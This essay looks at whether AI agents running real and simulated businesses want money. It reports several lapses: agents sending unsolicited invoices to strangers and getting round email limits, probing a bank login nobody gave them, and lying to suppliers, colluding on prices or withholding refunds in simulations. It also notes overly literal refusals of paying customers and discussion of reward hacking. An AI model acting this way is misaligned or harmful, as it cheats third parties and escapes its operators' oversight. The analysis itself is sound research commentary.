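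Build Fast with AI calls the episode "a specification failure dressed up as a safety incident". On this view, the agents were told to maximise revenue, found it hard to win genuine customers in three days, and did what seemed most likely to bring in money. Nobody had told them not to bill strangers, because a human would not need to be told that.

This is partly right, because the instruction contained no limits, and a sentence banning unsolicited invoices might well have prevented them. But Qwen raised the objection itself and then found reasons to dismiss it, much as Claude Fable 5 did with price-fixing in simulation. A longer list of rules helps with the cases the owner thinks of in advance, and few owners would have thought of Stripe invoices as a way to send spam.

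Email providers limit sending to stop this kind of mass mailing, but both agents treated the limits as technical obstacles. Neither tried to hide this from Bottleneck Labs. Grok reported that the invoices had gone out and wrote, "this bypasses our email!"

### One model, a simulation and two real businesses

GPT-5.6 Sol, which Bottleneck Labs called Saul, behaved much better in the 72-hour test. It offered to fix a company's landing page (the first page a visitor sees) within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no replies.

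The same model averaged $9,619 in Vending-Bench 2, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard. The gap between that figure and zero is smaller than it looks, because after subtracting the $500 it started with, Sol made about $25 per simulated day, or $75 over three days. In the simulation, it also had a vending machine with a steady supply of customers. In the real test, it had three days to think of a business and find its first customer, which is harder.

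Sol had behaved worse in an earlier trial, where it took over an existing business. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it ran GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users, for 24 hours, with $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

The agent made some real improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app. Bot checks kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying adverts. It wrote politely to Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, to ask if it could mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed, and when another bot check stopped the agent from posting, he agreed to post for it.

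As the deadline approached, the agent sent a lot of unwanted email to the people who had tested the app. It also ordered a $99.50 campaign on TestFi, a service that pays people to try products. The agent planned to raise the user count with 50 paid testers, and it set up the campaign to give them an incentive to buy the app.

It struggled to pay the $99.50. It couldn't get the security code for its card from the bank's system, and its login for a second card had expired. It then tried to pay by bank transfer. It worked out which bank held the money behind its account, but couldn't log in there because Bottleneck Labs had given it only limited access. The agent was trying to spend its own budget, though probing a bank login that nobody gave it would look alarming in a log.

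GutCheck finished the day with 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent's balance had fallen by $99.50. The full loss of $447 presumably includes about $347 for running the model.

In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times. It began with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ended by making the app free to get more installations. An agent that was fond of money would be unlikely to do this. The agent had been told to grow the business and chose to measure growth in users, so it gave up income and spent cash to get them. About a month later, an agent running on the same model was told to make money and tried to sell a service instead. Each agent pursued the goal in its prompt, though their honesty varied.

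### Fifteen businesses and a ban on cold emails

Andon Labs ran a similar contest at the end of November with newer models and more rules. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* describes it as a benchmark in which AIs think of their own businesses and compete to make the most real-world profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, and every business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

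The agents could not contact strangers to sell them things. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. No person was supposed to help, although the agents could evidently send requests to a person.

All 15 businesses lost money. In the table, the amount spent is the revenue plus the loss.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spent | Total loss |
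|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 |

The losses do not include the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs has not published.

Astra came first because it did the least. It spent only about $65 per business on advertising, filed 21 requests for human help and would not accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf. It also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule very literally. Andon Labs says Astra did so little because it had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. The calculation was correct in that an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three.

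The earlier GPT-6 Astra made more money than any other model in Vending-Bench 2, and did so without lying. Its successor's zero sales are therefore poor evidence that it lacks business skill, let alone that it is indifferent to profit. The simulation charges a daily fee even when an agent does nothing, whereas the November contest had no charge for inactivity.

Fable sold the most. Builders paid $316 for reports on whether their plans met energy rules, and two families or funeral homes paid a total of $338 for same-day funeral programmes. But the funeral business lost $503 because the agent spent about $841 on it.

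All 12 sales in the contest came through Google adverts. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,642 in revenue, and Fable's five businesses together would have lost only about $70. This estimate ignores any extra cost of serving more customers, but it suggests that Fable's problem was persuading people to buy once they reached its websites.

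Fable also refused to enter a made-up date of birth on a form, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon entered made-up dates twice and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Neither act directly gained Neon any money, but both show that it would rather say something false than let a form or a customer's question delay it. Neon also asked people for less help than any other model did.

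Faisal reports nothing like Qwen's invoices. The ban on approaching strangers may be the main reason, but the contest also used different models. Running Qwen 3.8 under Andon Labs' rules would be a simple way to find out how much of the difference comes from the rules.

The ranking could easily change in another round, because each model had only five businesses and they traded for just over three days before Christmas. A seasonal business such as Santa Picked Up, which Fable ran, might do very differently in March.

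### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, has had far more money and time than the agents in these short contests. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells games, tote bags, candles and books. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the premises and, as Blooloop quotes the company, let Luna "do whatever it wanted with it". KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna was given $100,000 and told to turn a profit.

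Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and had more control over its business than Claudius ever had. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the start, lists a bank account, purchasing, sales data, email, a phone system and hiring among the things the agent controls.

According to the post, somebody had asked why Luna didn't just mine Bitcoin and run the shop as a hobby. Luna answered that a real business teaches it things that "pure computation can't", such as how to deal with suppliers who stop replying. The reply doesn't mention money, which is slightly odd for an agent whose goal is profit. It may also be what a model thinks a likeable shopkeeper would write. But Luna had $100,000 and, on paper, permission to do whatever it wanted, and it used them for consignment deals with local artists and a book club. If it had any interest in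 a larger or less supervised source of income, it could have said so in its answer.

Luna's purchases were less sensible. KTVU mentions large, unnecessary orders within the first two weeks, and candles are the main example in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Surplus candles use up the shop's cash and space, so over-ordering hurts the agent's own goal.

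Luna told KTVU that it could turn a profit in three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summed up a visit by the news site SFGate as "no customers, nothing useful, and losing money fast".

Luna advertised for staff, interviewed the applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. This is the right way to treat people who work in an experiment, and it may have been necessary, given the low wage that Claudius offered its security guard. It also means that Luna can't improve its results by holding back wages, as Claude Opus 4.6 improved its simulated results by holding back refunds.

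In August, Luna became known as the first AI to fire a person. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna warned the worker repeatedly and then recommended the dismissal, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and somebody had to remind it.

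KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) reports that some campaigners saw the dismissal as the start of an age of "robo-bosses". It is reasonable to worry about software that can make people lose their jobs, but this case is weak evidence that Luna wants control over people. A human manager would probably have acted well before the seventeenth late shift, and a manager keen on power would not have needed reminding, as Luna did, of a rule that allowed it to use that power.

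Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. That is a bit harsh, since the shop has shown things a simulation could not, such as how an agent handles an employee who keeps turning up late. But the criticism does affect how to read the results. If publicity is worth a lot to Andon Labs, it can afford to keep a losing shop open longer than an ordinary owner would. Luna's post says that "the novelty brings people in once", and these curious visitors distort the sales, as curious donors distorted the AI Village's fundraising.

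### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, run by an agent called Mona. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, specifically Gemini 3.1 Pro according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. Andon Labs gave the agent a lease and some starting capital and told it to run the café profitably, as Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports. Mona applied for the permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and hired two people to make the coffee.

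The café's results were mixed at best, despite the optimistic title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* gives sales of just over $5,700 against an original budget of more than $21,000, much of which had already been spent. Much of the spending was on setup, so the early figures do not show whether the café could cover its running costs. Sales are also not profit, because the café has to pay for beans, rent and a barista.

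Mona's orders were stranger than Luna's. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account of the first week, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept going off, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

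Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, blames Mona's limited context window. Newser quotes her as saying that once an old order drops out of the window, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This would explain repeat orders, but not the eggs or the canned tomatoes, because avoiding those mistakes would have required knowing what the kitchen could do and what people like in a sandwich.

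Simulated vending machines can hide this sort of weakness. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model in the same family, was the first record-holder on Vending-Bench 2, where an agent needs to know what a product costs and how fast it sells, but not how to cook it. The simulation also had nobody to correct the agent's plans. Mona had two baristas who told it when a plan would make a mess of the oven, and their help doesn't appear in the sales figures.

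One of the baristas, Grzelczak, thought the job advert was a joke because it came out on 1 April, but he got the job after a 30-minute interview with the agent. He told reporters that the pay was good, though he was less satisfied with his right to disconnect from work. An agent that runs at all hours can easily overlook its staff's need for rest. Messages at the wrong hour are a burden on the person who receives them, but an agent can send them without any wish to dominate people.

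Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that Andon Labs wanted to see which ethical questions come up when an AI employs people. Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Mona can order the food but can't be sued or pay damages. An agent in that position controls money without bearing the risks that make most owners careful with it, and Mona's order of 22.5 kg of tomatoes is an inexpensive example of what can result.

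### A chatbot that asked for money

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, is often described as the first AI to become rich. In 2024 it posted about wanting money, and that July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Later that year an anonymous person launched a cryptocurrency based on one of the bot's favourite jokes, the bot promoted it, and the price rose sharply.

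Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, had trained the model on text he selected, could decide which of its posts went out, and looked after the wallet. Truth Terminal therefore did not have custody of the money in the way Luna does. It produced text asking for money, and people paid because they found the text entertaining.

The requests are some evidence, because a model that often produces requests for money might behave differently with a bank account from one that never does. But Ayrey chose the training text and the posts, and this shaped what the public saw so much that it is hard to tell how far the requests were due to the model. The case is weaker evidence of an agent gathering resources than Qwen's invoices, although it brought in far more.

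### Nineteen ping-pong balls

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents spent money for people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with a budget of $100. The agents haggled on Slack for a week and closed deals without asking anyone for approval.

In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agents could commit their owners' money but never held it, because Anthropic paid out the budgets afterwards as gift cards, adding what each person had earned and subtracting what they had spent.

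Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, it assigned some people the larger model Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Opus once sold a broken folding bike for $65, when Haiku had sold the same bike to the same person for $38. These differences are sizeable, since the median item cost $12. They reflect bargaining skill, and any gains went to the person the agent represented.

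The instructions people gave their agents had surprisingly little effect on prices. Some people told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay significantly less. Anthropic doubts that the agents were just bad at following instructions, since one kept up the manner of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its owner had asked. Andon Labs saw something similar with Seymour Cash, which talked like a ruthless capitalist but kept approving refunds.

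One employee, Mikaela, told her agent to buy something for itself for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls listed as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility", and the agent selling them responded enthusiastically.

This purchase had no business purpose, which is rare in these trials. Mikaela suggested it, gave permission and set the price limit, so it is not clear evidence that the agent wants things of its own. The agent could have spent up to $100 without anyone stopping it, but it stayed $2 under the price limit, which only its instructions enforced. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf.

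## What losing money and losing focus show about propensity

Most of the agents that ran real businesses lost money, and many agents in the early simulations stopped working long before their runs ended. It is tempting to conclude that such agents have no appetite for money. The argument runs as follows:

1. An acquisitive agent would take an easy profit.
2. These agents left easy profits untaken.
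3. Therefore, these agents are not acquisitive.

The second premise is shaky because a profit is easy only for an agent that can see it and reach it. Most of the failures in the first Vending-Bench began when an agent that was trying to sell things got a delivery wrong, so it failed to make a profit rather than passing one up. The $100 offer for Irn-Bru is a better example of passing up a profit, since a customer made the offer directly to Claudius.

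The first premise has bigger problems. An acquisitive agent will pass up an easy profit if it is unable to take it, if it wants something else more at that moment, such as to please the customer, or if it is no longer pursuing the same goal. Each of these is a rival explanation for the losses. Romero and colleagues allow for a similar problem in their method. They expect a propensity alone to decide whether an agent succeeds at a test item only if the agent's capabilities and other propensities are irrelevant to that item, and both are highly relevant to running a shop.

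### How much one loss should count

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. Here it is the probability of a loss if the agent has the trait, divided by the probability of a loss if it doesn't. Multiplying the earlier odds that the agent has the trait by this ratio gives the odds after a loss is observed, so a ratio close to 1 changes the odds very little.

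Suppose an observer starts with even odds that an agent is acquisitive and then sees it lose money. The loss rates in this table are invented.

| Agent | Loses with the trait | Loses without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the trait after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| Capable | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 25% |

To see where the 49% comes from, imagine 200 weak agents, half of them acquisitive. Ninety of the acquisitive agents lose money, and so do 95 of the others. Of these 185 losers, 90 (49%) have the trait. Among 200 capable agents, only 80 would lose money, and 20 of those (25%) would have the trait. A loss is therefore better evidence about the trait when the agent could have avoided it.

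About 20 losses by the weak agent would count as much as one by the capable agent, but only if those losses were independent. They usually aren't, because a model that misreads delivery emails will probably do so in run after run. Mistakes also tended to recur in *MortarBench* (2026), which tested AI models on mortgage applications and asked each question with two different sets of documents. One Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to answer wrongly on the second set when it had answered wrongly on the first as when it had answered correctly. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. Some of this may be because a hard question is hard with either set of documents.

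A capable agent's loss is strong evidence against the trait only if capable agents without the trait lose money much more often than those with it. A capable agent without the trait would lose money 60% of the time only if something pulled it away from profit, such as customers begging for discounts. If it simply followed an instruction to make money, it would do about as well as an acquisitive agent. If the loss rates were 10% with the trait and 12% without it, a loss would lower the probability of the trait only from 50% to about 45%.

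Nobody knows the real loss rates for any of these agents. An experimenter could roughly estimate how often a greedy agent loses money by instructing an agent to be greedy and counting its losses. Andon Labs came close to doing this with Seymour Cash, which had orders to put profit first but still approved most requests for leniency. Similar generosity from Claudius is therefore weak evidence that Claudius wasn't greedy. Being told to be greedy isn't the same as being greedy, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

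### Ability that agents leave unused

Claudius probably lost money early on in good part because it lacked ability, since newer models and better tools made the shop profitable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. It proposes studying an agent's actions alongside the beliefs and plans that researchers can decode from the model's internal activity. In a vending business, this might reveal whether an agent really believed its goods had arrived.

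A loss doesn't show a lack of effort either. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had AI models run a coffee-roasting firm for 90 simulated days. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210 on average, while a program that did nothing lost $2,806, almost $2,600 more.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure effort separately from ability. They compared a model's score at a task with the score it could have reached by using all of its ability:

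goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly off. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job, then simulated how tall a tower it would build with estimates that accurate. Suppose two random blocks make a 15 cm tower, the simulated tower is 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 2/3, meaning it used about two thirds of its ability.

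Most of the eight models did not use their full ability. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, even though that task depended on the measurements. When Everitt and colleagues told one model to "really go for it", it did better but still fell short. These results show that an agent can miss gains even when it is able to get them and does not dislike the reward. It may stop checking too early, as Claudius did with the cost of tungsten.

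The two most goal-directed models in these tests were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind Claudius in its first, loss-making month, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had done badly in the first Vending-Bench. A general failure to pursue assigned goals is therefore a poor explanation for their business problems. But stacking at most five blocks is a short task, and a model can use its full ability on it without being able to keep a business going for months.

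Researchers can rule out inability by making the choice easy. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote simple multiple-choice questions so that a model's skill would not limit its score. *PropensityBench* (2025) describes a similar approach for dangerous abilities, in which simulated tools do the difficult part and agents only choose whether to use them. A shop experiment could include a tool that moves spare cash to the agent's own account. If the agent did not use it, that would be better evidence about acquisitiveness than a month of bad pricing.

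### Wanting to please more than wanting money

Anthropic compares its shop agents' decisions to those of a friend who just wants to be nice. This comparison fits many of the discounts and refunds in the office shops, but it can't explain the losses in the first Vending-Bench, where customers never spoke to the agent.

An agent could like money and still give it away because it likes pleasing people more. Claudius's discounts suggest that any taste it had for money was usually weaker than its inclination to grant customers' requests. But the discounts are evidence only about situations in which customers were asking for things. A weak taste for money could still determine what an agent does when no customer is around.

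### Drifting away from profit

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how firmly agents hold to a goal when others push them towards a different one. Each agent managed the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its prompt gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each goal had its own group of suitable stocks. The agent then received news stories and emails from staff and investors arguing for the other goal, but none ordered it to switch.

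Arike and colleagues score goal drift by comparing an agent's runs with and without pressure. The score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent puts into the right stocks under pressure. An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. They tested four models, with 20 runs for each condition.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both scored above 0.9 with the profit goal, which means they almost completely abandoned it.

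This is better evidence about attitudes to money than most of the shop losses, because buying a profitable stock takes about as much skill as buying a green one. If the agents had leaned towards profit, arguments for profit should have moved them more than arguments for lower emissions, but the opposite happened. Arike and colleagues don't know whether this reflects the models' own preferences or differences between the two sets of messages. The profits also belonged to the firm, so the result is weak evidence of whether an agent would want money for itself.

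The agents' tendency to please probably contributed here too. While designing the messages, Arike and colleagues found that appeals to helpfulness worked better than blunt demands. One such appeal was an email about how the agent could help pension funds by changing course.

They also tested for what they call intrinsification, a danger closer to acquisitiveness, in which an agent adopts a means to an end, such as making money, as a permanent goal. The agents had to make profits for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then notice that they had reached the target and switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well even after 64 trading quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and its purchases never drifted in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

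The agents drifted more by failing to sell their old, profitable stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. Arike and colleagues found signs that the agents kept these stocks against instructions because they were copying their own earlier behaviour, rather than out of greed. Drift was mostly much lower when the profit-making phase was replaced with filler text of the same length, but it was high when the agents' own earlier replies were instead replaced with nonsense. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

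*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a more explicit prompt. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit. GPT-4o mini still drifted under the same conditions, so the explicit prompt can't fully explain the improvement.

However, the newer models were less reliable when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Menon and colleagues also reversed the order of the goals, so that agents had to cut emissions first and then maximise profits. After a long first phase, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini put new money into profitable stocks, as instructed, but failed to sell the green ones. The 2025 agents had held on to profitable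 stocks in the same way. Inertia explains both results, but a taste for money can't explain why agents kept the green stocks.

A shop agent reads its own recent actions before each new step, so bad behaviour can reinforce itself. The o3-mini agent in Vending-Bench that kept writing out its tool requests as sentences may be an example. Backlund and Petersson found that every model used its tools much less per day after about 120 simulated days. A long record of waiting for the next day may make an agent more likely to wait again.

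Claude 3.5 Sonnet was steady in the trading task, but when running a vending business it reported a $2 fee to the FBI. As a trader it had a fixed routine each quarter, whereas the vending business required it to deal with a delivery that hadn't arrived. How long an agent keeps to its goal therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a single run in which a model loses focus is weak evidence about what it would pursue elsewhere.

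### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the same wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 to 1.

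Suppose two shop agents should each make $1,000 per run. Agent A makes $600 every time. Agent B makes $600 in half of its runs and $1,400 in the other half. Both always miss the target by $400, so their total error is the same. But A's error is all bias and B's is all variance, which gives them error-incoherence scores of 0 and 1 respectively. An agent that secretly pocketed $400 in every run would produce the same results as A.

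Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Errors were also more random in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same problem, even though both succeeded about equally often.

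On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts made the errors less random, but a shop agent can't do this with a purchase it has already made, such as 40 tungsten cubes.

The blog summary by Hägele and colleagues drew strong objections on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM argues that in most of the experiments larger models were as coherent as smaller ones, or more so. RobertM also points out that a model with a tiny total error could still get a very high incoherence score, and that a consistent error caused by a lack of ability is different from one caused by a lack of propensity. This distinction applies equally to the argument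 from untaken profit, since agent A isn't a thief if it makes $600 every time because it can't do any better.

One of the researchers accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety, and they revised the blog post. In a longer reply under RobertM's post, a member of the team defended the paper and called the link between task length and random errors "extremely robust".

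That link may have a simpler cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. This explanation fits multiple-choice exams well, but it fits software repairs less well because they have no list of answers to choose from. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure groups together failures with different causes and fixes.

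The vending failures of early 2025 combined both kinds of error. The agents kept making the same mistake about deliveries but reacted to it in very different ways. The runs ended so differently that the failures look more like confusion than the steady pursuit of some other goal.

Claudius's errors were more one-sided, and most favoured the customer. With random pricing errors, it should have overcharged about as often as it undercharged, and a greedy agent's errors should have favoured the shop. The pattern therefore fits a wish to please and counts somewhat against greed. The direction of the errors is more informative than the size of the loss, but it was influenced by the customers, who complained about high prices and had no reason to complain about low ones.

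### What follows from the losses

With the instructions and tools they had, the agents that lost money did not behave like steady accumulators, which would keep gathering money through distractions, setbacks and months of routine. This describes what the agents did, not why, so it holds whichever of the rival explanations is right. It was also useful in practice, because someone who put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of an office fridge in 2025 had much more reason to worry about bankruptcy than about hoarding.

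Later models are better at making money and staying on task. In CoffeeBench, where each firm started with $7,000 in cash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an average of $15,925 in 90 simulated days and GPT-6 Astra made $14,369. Agents this capable can follow a plan for much longer, whatever the plan is. Menon and colleagues warn that deceptive agents currently pose less risk because agents fail to stick to goals, and that this limit would not apply to agents that resist drift. For example, the fundraising agents that spent their days on trackers and duplicate documents would also have had trouble carrying out a secret plan to divert the donations.

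Different instructions could also change the result. In the trading task, a few extra sentences telling the agents to care only about their assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift caused by outside pressure. An agent that gives away its stock when told to "generate profits" might therefore protect its money closely under a stricter prompt.

The losses are least informative about situations where resources would serve an agent's own ends. Arike and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues tested only goals that they wrote into the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that three of their seven tasks accounted for 85% of the shortcuts, so an agent that behaves well in one situation may not in another. For example, an agent with custody of an account might learn that its server will shut down unless somebody pays the bill, and the account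 might hold enough to pay it. Claudius never faced that choice, so its losses on tungsten cubes are a poor guide to what it would have done.

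## What ruthless profit-seeking under orders shows about propensity

Ruthless profit-seeking might show that an agent wants money, even though losing money doesn't show that an agent is indifferent to it. Several 2026 models lied to suppliers, withheld refunds and organised cartels in Andon Labs' vending simulations. People who do such things usually want the money, or power over their victims, so it is natural to suspect the same of the models.

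When an agent overrides its scruples to make a profit, there is more reason to suspect that it strongly wants the money, but it may only be following instructions. Andon Labs had told Claude Fable 5 to pursue a higher balance, and quotes it as reasoning that a deal was "technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant" before it went ahead.

### Following orders in a game

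Andon Labs told the agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance, and said it would judge them on nothing else. Many of them also knew or suspected that they were in a simulation, where lying may be like bluffing at poker. The simulated suppliers cheat too, which suggests that cheating is part of the game. An agent that cared about money only because of its instructions might therefore act just like a greedy one. If so, the lies and cartels are about equally likely from either kind of agent, and are almost no evidence of greed.

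The comparison with poker isn't perfect, because poker players have agreed to rules that allow bluffing, whereas the agents only had a broad phrase to interpret. A sales manager who tells staff to do "whatever it takes" this quarter doesn't usually mean they should forge quotes, and most employees would know that.

Some models stayed honest under much the same instructions. GPT-6 Astra earned the highest balance without lying, GPT-5.5 gave suppliers accurate prices, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude on ethical grounds. If the prompt were enough to produce lies and cartels, these models should have produced them too. Differences between developers don't fully explain the behaviour either. Vending Times reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol, also made by OpenAI, suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

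So the conduct depends partly on the model, but on what about the model? Suppose that an agent lies whenever

d × g > r

where g is the money the lie would bring in, d is how strongly the agent wants money, and r is its reluctance to lie. Take a false quote that would save $35. An agent with d = 1 and r = 20 tells the lie, and an agent with d = 1 and r = 100 doesn't, although both want money equally. An agent with r = 100 and d = 3 also lies, because 3 × 35 is 105. Someone who sees only the lie can't tell whether the agent had little reluctance or a lot of desire.

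Astra earned far more by honest means than Claude Opus 5.5 did while lying to suppliers. Balances mostly measure ability, so this doesn't prove that Astra wanted money as much as the agents that lied did, but it also doesn't support the idea that they wanted it more.

The models also differed in the kinds of misconduct they committed. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices without lying, whereas Opus 5.5 lied but refused to collude. If a strong desire for money caused both, a model that did one would tend to do the other. It seems more likely that each model had its own set of things it wouldn't do. A model could still desire money and be restrained from only some kinds of misconduct, for example if Anthropic had trained Opus 5.5 specifically to avoid cartels.

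The honest models therefore show that models differ in honesty and restraint under pressure. That difference matters to anyone choosing a model to run a shop, but it does not yet show that models differ in their propensity to seek resources.

### Four explanations for the same conduct

The simplest explanation is that the agents were obeying Andon Labs, which asked for the largest possible balance. If this is right, adding an instruction to deal honestly should stop most of the lies, and an agent given a different task should stop pursuing money. Obedience alone doesn't explain why Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 behaved so differently, unless they interpreted "whatever it takes" differently.

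Another possibility is a score habit, meaning that training has taught the model to work out how it will be graded and do whatever gets a high grade. Such a model would pursue cash on Vending-Bench because cash is the score. It would pursue any other score just as hard, even against the wishes of the person giving the instructions.

A model might also be playing a role. It has read about many ruthless traders, and a contest with rivals, price wars and a single winner seems to suit such a character. If so, the model should stay in character even when this doesn't raise profits, much as Seymour Cash kept talking about an empire, but drop the act when real people could get hurt. Fable 5's wish to control a rival's supply chain fits the role of a fictional monopolist, but such a character would probably also commit insurance fraud, which Fable 5 refused to do.

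Finally, the conduct could be instrumental acquisition. Some of it clearly was in a weak sense, since control over a rival helps an agent earn the balance it was told to earn. It would be more worrying if the model were gathering resources for a goal of its own. Vending-Bench is an odd place to look for this, because simulated dollars are worth nothing once the run ends. A model with outside goals would have little use for them unless it mistook them for real money or expected a good score to help it in another way, such as by making its developer more likely to deploy it.

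More than one of these explanations can be true. A model might start a cartel out of a habit of maximising its score, and then describe it the way a film villain would.

### Models that side with their grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do the tasks, or it may learn to guess what the grader will score highly, which researchers call reward-seeking. The evidence for reward-seeking comes mostly from programming tasks.

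Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that steered a boat in circles because this earned points. The program hacked its reward without any concept of reward. By contrast, a model that decides not to cheat on a programming task because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward while behaving as intended. Opus 4.8 turned down some collusion for a similar reason, after considering how the simulation might punish it.

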